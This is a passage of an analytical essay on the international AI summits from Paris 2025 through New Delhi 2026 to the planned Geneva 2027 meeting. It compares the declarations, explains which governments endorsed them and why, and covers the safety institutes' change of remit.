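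Vance's last argument was against partnering with authoritarian regimes. In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that such regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and that his government would block these efforts. He also warned other countries against the regimes' cheap, subsidised technology. He did not name China, but the reference was clear. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was also at the summit.

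Vance did allow that not "all concerns about safety go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He was right that rules can protect established companies and that safety policy has costs. But he did not answer the British case for independent testing, and a country can test models for dangerous abilities while it builds power stations.

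### Two refusals for different reasons

The United States gave no immediate explanation for not signing, according to Reuters, and Vance set out his government's policy without discussing the text. The United States probably objected to some of what the statement endorsed, which included the UN's development goals and Global Digital Compact, gender equality and environmental sustainability. President Trump had ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. Washington endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, so its objection was probably to this statement and not to summit declarations in general.

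On the day Britain refused to sign, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that it would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The government then said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", as CSIS reports, and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Britain joined separate initiatives on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

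On the official account, the American and British governments had nearly opposite complaints. Vance feared that governments would do too much, while Britain thought the statement offered too little. The press often reported that they shared a motive. AL24 News, for example, wrote that both had cited national interests and regulation.

Britain's reason is only half convincing. The Bletchley Declaration, which British officials had drafted, also offered little practical clarity on global governance. The complaint about security is stronger, because the Paris text does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The wording was not a last-minute surprise, since the Council of the European Union (2025) had sent it to member states' delegations on 7 February as the text "to be adopted", and by then any government that wanted it changed had very little time left. Starmer may also have wanted to avoid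 a public split with the new American administration, though his government did not give that as a reason.

### Two safety institutes change their names

Labour had won the British election of July 2024, and Starmer talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. He turned to Matt Clifford, Sunak's former sherpa, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan that the government adopted in January 2025. The plan called for more computing power, better access to public data and faster use of AI in public services.

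On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name matched Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign, but the narrower remit undercut Clifford's earlier claim that bias was a safety issue.

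The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, by voluntary agreement with the companies. It would also examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and resist what the department saw as unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Within five months of the summit, both governments had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, though they continued to test for some of the most serious risks.

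### Was Paris a missed opportunity?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to act faster to address AI's security risks and effects on employment, and to keep democracies ahead. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, was also disappointed. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that policymakers "can't seem to grasp how soon powerful AI systems could arrive".

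Others thought the broader agenda corrected a fault in the earlier meetings. Christy Hoffman, head of UNI Global Union, told the summit that AI risked becoming "yet another engine of inequality", a subject that had been marginal at Bletchley Park. Australia had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the Paris text as building on both.

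France argued that safety belonged inside a larger discussion. It could point to its new institute, to the statement's opening line on trust and to the many governments that would not have come to a meeting about frontier risk alone. This is a reasonable case for the summit's themes, since energy use and jobs are real problems and more governments had a say in them. It justifies the result less well, because the drafters could have widened the agenda without leaving out every specific danger that the same countries had recognised fifteen months earlier. The companies' safety frameworks were also due at this summit, and the leaders only noted the promises behind them.

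### The Paris Call of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Macron was speaking about AI very differently. On 14 October he devoted a whole defence council, his meeting with senior ministers and military chiefs, to AI, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. On 9 November he gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He said AI posed "real risks to our collective security", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

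The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Britain seems to have joined late. Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, took part in the call, but 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention signing.

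Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. The Canadian list has ten companies, and the Dutch list, which omits Japan's Sakana AI, has nine. Google, Meta and the governments of China and the United States did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, joined the discussion. India and South Korea, which had hosted summits, are on neither list. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments signed.

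The signatories made promises in three areas:

- **Testing.** They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish findings that are not sensitive. The risks they name include cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose known risks and build ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
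- **Warning.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines, and the qualification on independent testing leaves companies a lot of discretion. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to set their own limits. The Paris Call goes further in other ways, by covering models that a company uses internally but has not released and by protecting employees who raise the alarm.

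The Call returns to the concerns of Bletchley Park, including loss of control and weapons. Its signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork, along with the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which leaders from more than twenty countries had made on 21 September. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France had not signed that earlier call, so Macron's position had shifted somewhat in seven weeks. But he returned to these concerns at a meeting outside the summit series, and the Call lacked the American and Chinese support that Sunak's declaration had.

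## The Indian case for access and development: New Delhi and the handover to Geneva

As co-chair of the Paris summit, Narendra Modi asked for wider access to AI in developing countries. In February 2026 he hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South, and his government built the programme around that request. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* linked the summit's "Impact" branding to the question of how countries could adapt increasingly powerful AI to their own needs and industries.

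The Indian argument starts from scarcity. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, and many lack the computing power, data and skilled staff to make good use of models built elsewhere. Their governments can do little about a dangerous model in a Californian laboratory, but they have to decide whether AI can help a rural clinic or school, and the available models may barely work in the local languages. If rich countries spend every summit on the dangers of a technology that poorer ones cannot yet afford, the gap between them will grow.

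Even the American delegation, led by White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios, accepted much of this diagnosis. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that developing countries were falling behind and faced two extra barriers, shortages of money and technical skill. He also said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. By comparison, India's public computing portal had about 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the government announced plans for 20,000 more.

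In Paris, Modi had also called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks and uphold shared values, according to the Indian news site The Wire. Managing those risks matters to poor countries too, because a cyberattack can cross borders and does the most damage where defences are weak. His call for governance is much less evident in what his government asked others to endorse a year later.

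### The organisers and their working groups

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, linked the summit to India's domestic plans for AI development, which he wanted to be "frugal, sovereign and scalable". During the week, Indian developers showed what such AI could look like. The state-backed BharatGen project launched a model for 22 Indian languages with 17 billion parameters, a small number by current standards. The start-up Sarvam AI launched two larger models.

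Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the ministry's AI programme, had co-led the Paris summit's governance working group with Henri Verdier. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, answered publicly for the event, including when parts of it went wrong.

The organisers grouped the agenda under three "sutras" (Sanskrit for "threads"): People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups prepared the results, and their subjects became the seven "chakras", or wheels, of the joint text. The group on safe and trusted AI produced a guidance note and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, standard tests and good practice. The Commons could be useful to a government with no testing institute of its own, but it is voluntary, so developers do not have to run the tests.

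The declaration renamed two of the groups' subjects. "Safe and trusted AI" became "secure and trusted AI", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "access for social empowerment". The Trump administration disliked the words "safe" and "inclusion", so the changes may have helped India win American support.

### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a short passage on each of the seven pillars. Each states a general aim and then mentions something a working group had prepared.

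| Pillar | What the signatories recognised | What the working groups prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | All countries need affordable connectivity, infrastructure and AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Open-source and other accessible tools can help AI spread across sectors | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
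| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policies all matter | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
| Science | More research infrastructure would help scientists in every country to use AI | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI can give people better access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging lessons, still in development |
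| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources makes efficient systems important | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The declaration's drafters used the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. They also had signatories "take note of" most of the initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without approving it. A country could therefore endorse the declaration and ignore the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which comes closest to India's central demand. The Bletchley Declaration had also supported helping developing countries build AI capacity. India made that the main subject, but no one promised computing power, data or money in the joint text.

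The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. The signatories acknowledged that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects", without naming any. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the new edition of the International AI Safety Report. They also did not refer to any previous summit, whereas the Paris statement had at least noted the promises companies made in Seoul.

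Governments had settled nearly all of this before their leaders travelled. The final text differs from the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February only in small corrections to the language and the list of endorsers.

One of the promises companies made in New Delhi was to work with governments on datasets and tests for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Each organisation can choose its own tools and methods. The promise addresses a real weakness, because a model that does well on English tests may give a farmer bad advice in Bhojpuri, and its safeguards may also work less well in that language. But unlike the Seoul promise, it does not commit developers to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control.

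### Who endorsed it, and when

India announced the declaration on 21 February 2026 with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, The National (2026) reported the next day. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By the end of May the foreign ministry listed 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD, the UN fund for agricultural development.

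This was the widest support that any of the summits had won. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list. It includes rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and Cuba and the United States. They could all accept the text partly because it required nothing of them.

Support was thinner in some of the places India most wanted to speak for. Only twelve of Africa's 54 countries are on the May list, and South Africa and Nigeria are not among them. The African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement, is also absent.

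### Why Washington and London signed this time

The American decision to endorse the declaration is fairly easy to explain from the text. The drafters left out gender equality and the UN programmes, which had probably put Washington off the Paris statement, and promised respect for "national sovereignty" in the opening section. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the endorsement noteworthy after the Paris refusal and points to the declaration's "voluntary" and "non-binding" language.

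In its publicity, the Indian government went further than the declaration by announcing that the benefits of AI must be "equitably shared". The signatories wrote only that the benefits should be "shared by humanity". Kratsios would have found the Indian government's summary awkward to endorse, because in his speech to the summit he named equity and climate as examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that lead to bureaucracy.

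Britain's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. It had complained about the Paris statement's treatment of global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is even weaker on both. By the same standard, Britain would have refused again. The most obvious difference is that the United States was now willing to sign, which strengthens the suspicion that Starmer's government had wanted to avoid a public split with Washington in 2025. But it may also have decided that such a mild text was not worth a quarrel with India.

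### The American alternative to global governance

Kratsios led a delegation that included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He recalled Vance's speech in Paris and welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". But he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic, because other international meetings, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

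"We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that rules should be local because each country has its own needs, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. But he said some rules were necessary to earn the public's trust, and that the administration was working with legislators on a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

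He proposed that countries achieve "real AI sovereignty" by buying the best American technology and running it under their own control. He said countries that tried to build everything themselves would fall behind. To help them afford this, he announced new AI programmes at several American development and export finance agencies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps. Another scheme would fit partner countries' own AI companies into the American system.

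This was a more practical offer to poor countries than anything in the declaration, and it dealt directly with the shortages India had described. It would also make them customers of American companies. Kratsios assured them that the equipment would be theirs, but he also reminded India that President Biden's chip export rules had placed it in a "supposed second tier" until Trump repealed them. That history is a reason for caution, because a country that depends on American chips can lose access if American policy changes again.

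Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, told NBC News that the world would benefit if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China. He thought India rejected that view more confidently than any other country.

### Crowds, money and mistakes

The summit drew hundreds of thousands of people and representatives of more than 100 countries. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists the leaders of Brazil, France and Spain among the attendees, along with Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. One participant reported almost no Chinese presence, because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

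In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) put the announced investment at $200 billion. Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to the Indian broadcaster NewsX. As in Paris, these were promises of future spending, mostly by private companies with commercial reasons for making them. Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion by 2030 to bring AI to lower-income countries, which was closer to the summit's theme.

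The summit was poorly organised. Security guards cleared the halls for Modi's visit and left delegates without food or water. The organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, though many people had registered for that day. A start-up founder's devices disappeared from his stand, and the Delhi police later recovered them.

In the most embarrassing episode, a representative of Galgotias University presented a robot dog as the university's own work. Social media users recognised it as a product of the Chinese company Unitree. Vaishnaw had shared a video of it, which later disappeared from his account. Krishnan said the government did not want exhibitors to show things that were not theirs. The organisers quickly told the university to leave, but they had failed to check the exhibits at a summit meant to display Indian technology.

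### Was it more than a trade fair?

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported complaints that the declaration was too generic to protect the public, and noted that it contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, criticized the declaration for setting out principles without any means of holding governments to them. It called for the UN's Global Dialogue to supply measurable indicators and rules on transparency.

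The Indian side answered by pointing to the number of endorsers. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, described the endorsements as evidence of "a broad-based global consensus". Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success". The endorsers did agree, but on very little. The declaration's lack of legal force was not India's fault, since no summit declaration has any, but the Bletchley signatories had at least named particular dangers.

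The complaint about a trade fair describes the event accurately. Modi opened an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors on 16 February, three days before the leaders met, and the organisers extended it by a day because of demand. But an exhibition makes sense if the aim is to spread useful technology. A health official from a small country may learn more from a working diagnostic tool than from another speech about principles. India could reasonably hold both an exhibition and a leaders' meeting, and the exhibition did not prevent its diplomats from negotiating a stronger text.

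Some critics also objected that company executives had their own roundtable with government leaders, while trade unions, human rights groups and other civil society organisations had no meeting of similar rank. Companies had also joined governments at Bletchley Park, where Sunak wanted them to agree to outside testing. India wanted investment and wider use of AI, and could hardly get either without the companies. That explains why the executives were there, but not why people who might lose work to AI had no comparable access, especially at a summit about who benefits from it.

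### Geneva, June 2027

Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would host the next summit. He called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Swiss officials told the Indian news site ThePrint in June that they had chosen the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect inclusivity and neutrality.

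The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre. Albert Rösti's department, which covers the environment, transport, energy and communications, leads the preparations. In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate, to shape the summit's direction, bring in senior participants and encourage new initiatives. She was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and the first person to serve two full terms in that post. None of the earlier sherpas and envoys had led an international scientific institution of that size.

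The Geneva summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, expects the main event to cost about six million francs and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results, which would avoid one of the complaints about New Delhi.

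The second priority uses the word "safe" again, but about the use of AI, and does not clearly cover the development of dangerous models. In July, Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats to recognise, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted developing countries to take part fully in AI, so India's main concern will remain on the agenda. BAKOM's official description, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), leaves room to respond to new developments but does not mention frontier risk.

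In early October, Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues proposed a motion that would require the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe risks from the most capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

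The government has been more receptive to another motion, with sponsors from all the parliamentary groups. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wrote on 25 November that after some hesitation the Federal Council now recommends accepting it. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, wants Geneva to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy and the largest banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers still mostly check their own models, and suggests that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute could do it.

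Andrey is promoting his own motion, and support for it does not commit the Swiss government to everything in his column. As of late November, the published priorities still left out frontier risk, and the government had refused to seek a binding treaty on it. But both of Andrey's demands resemble what Britain wanted in 2023, and Gianotti still has time to include them.

The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, has a much larger stake in the AI industry than Switzerland, including its planned data centre campus in France.
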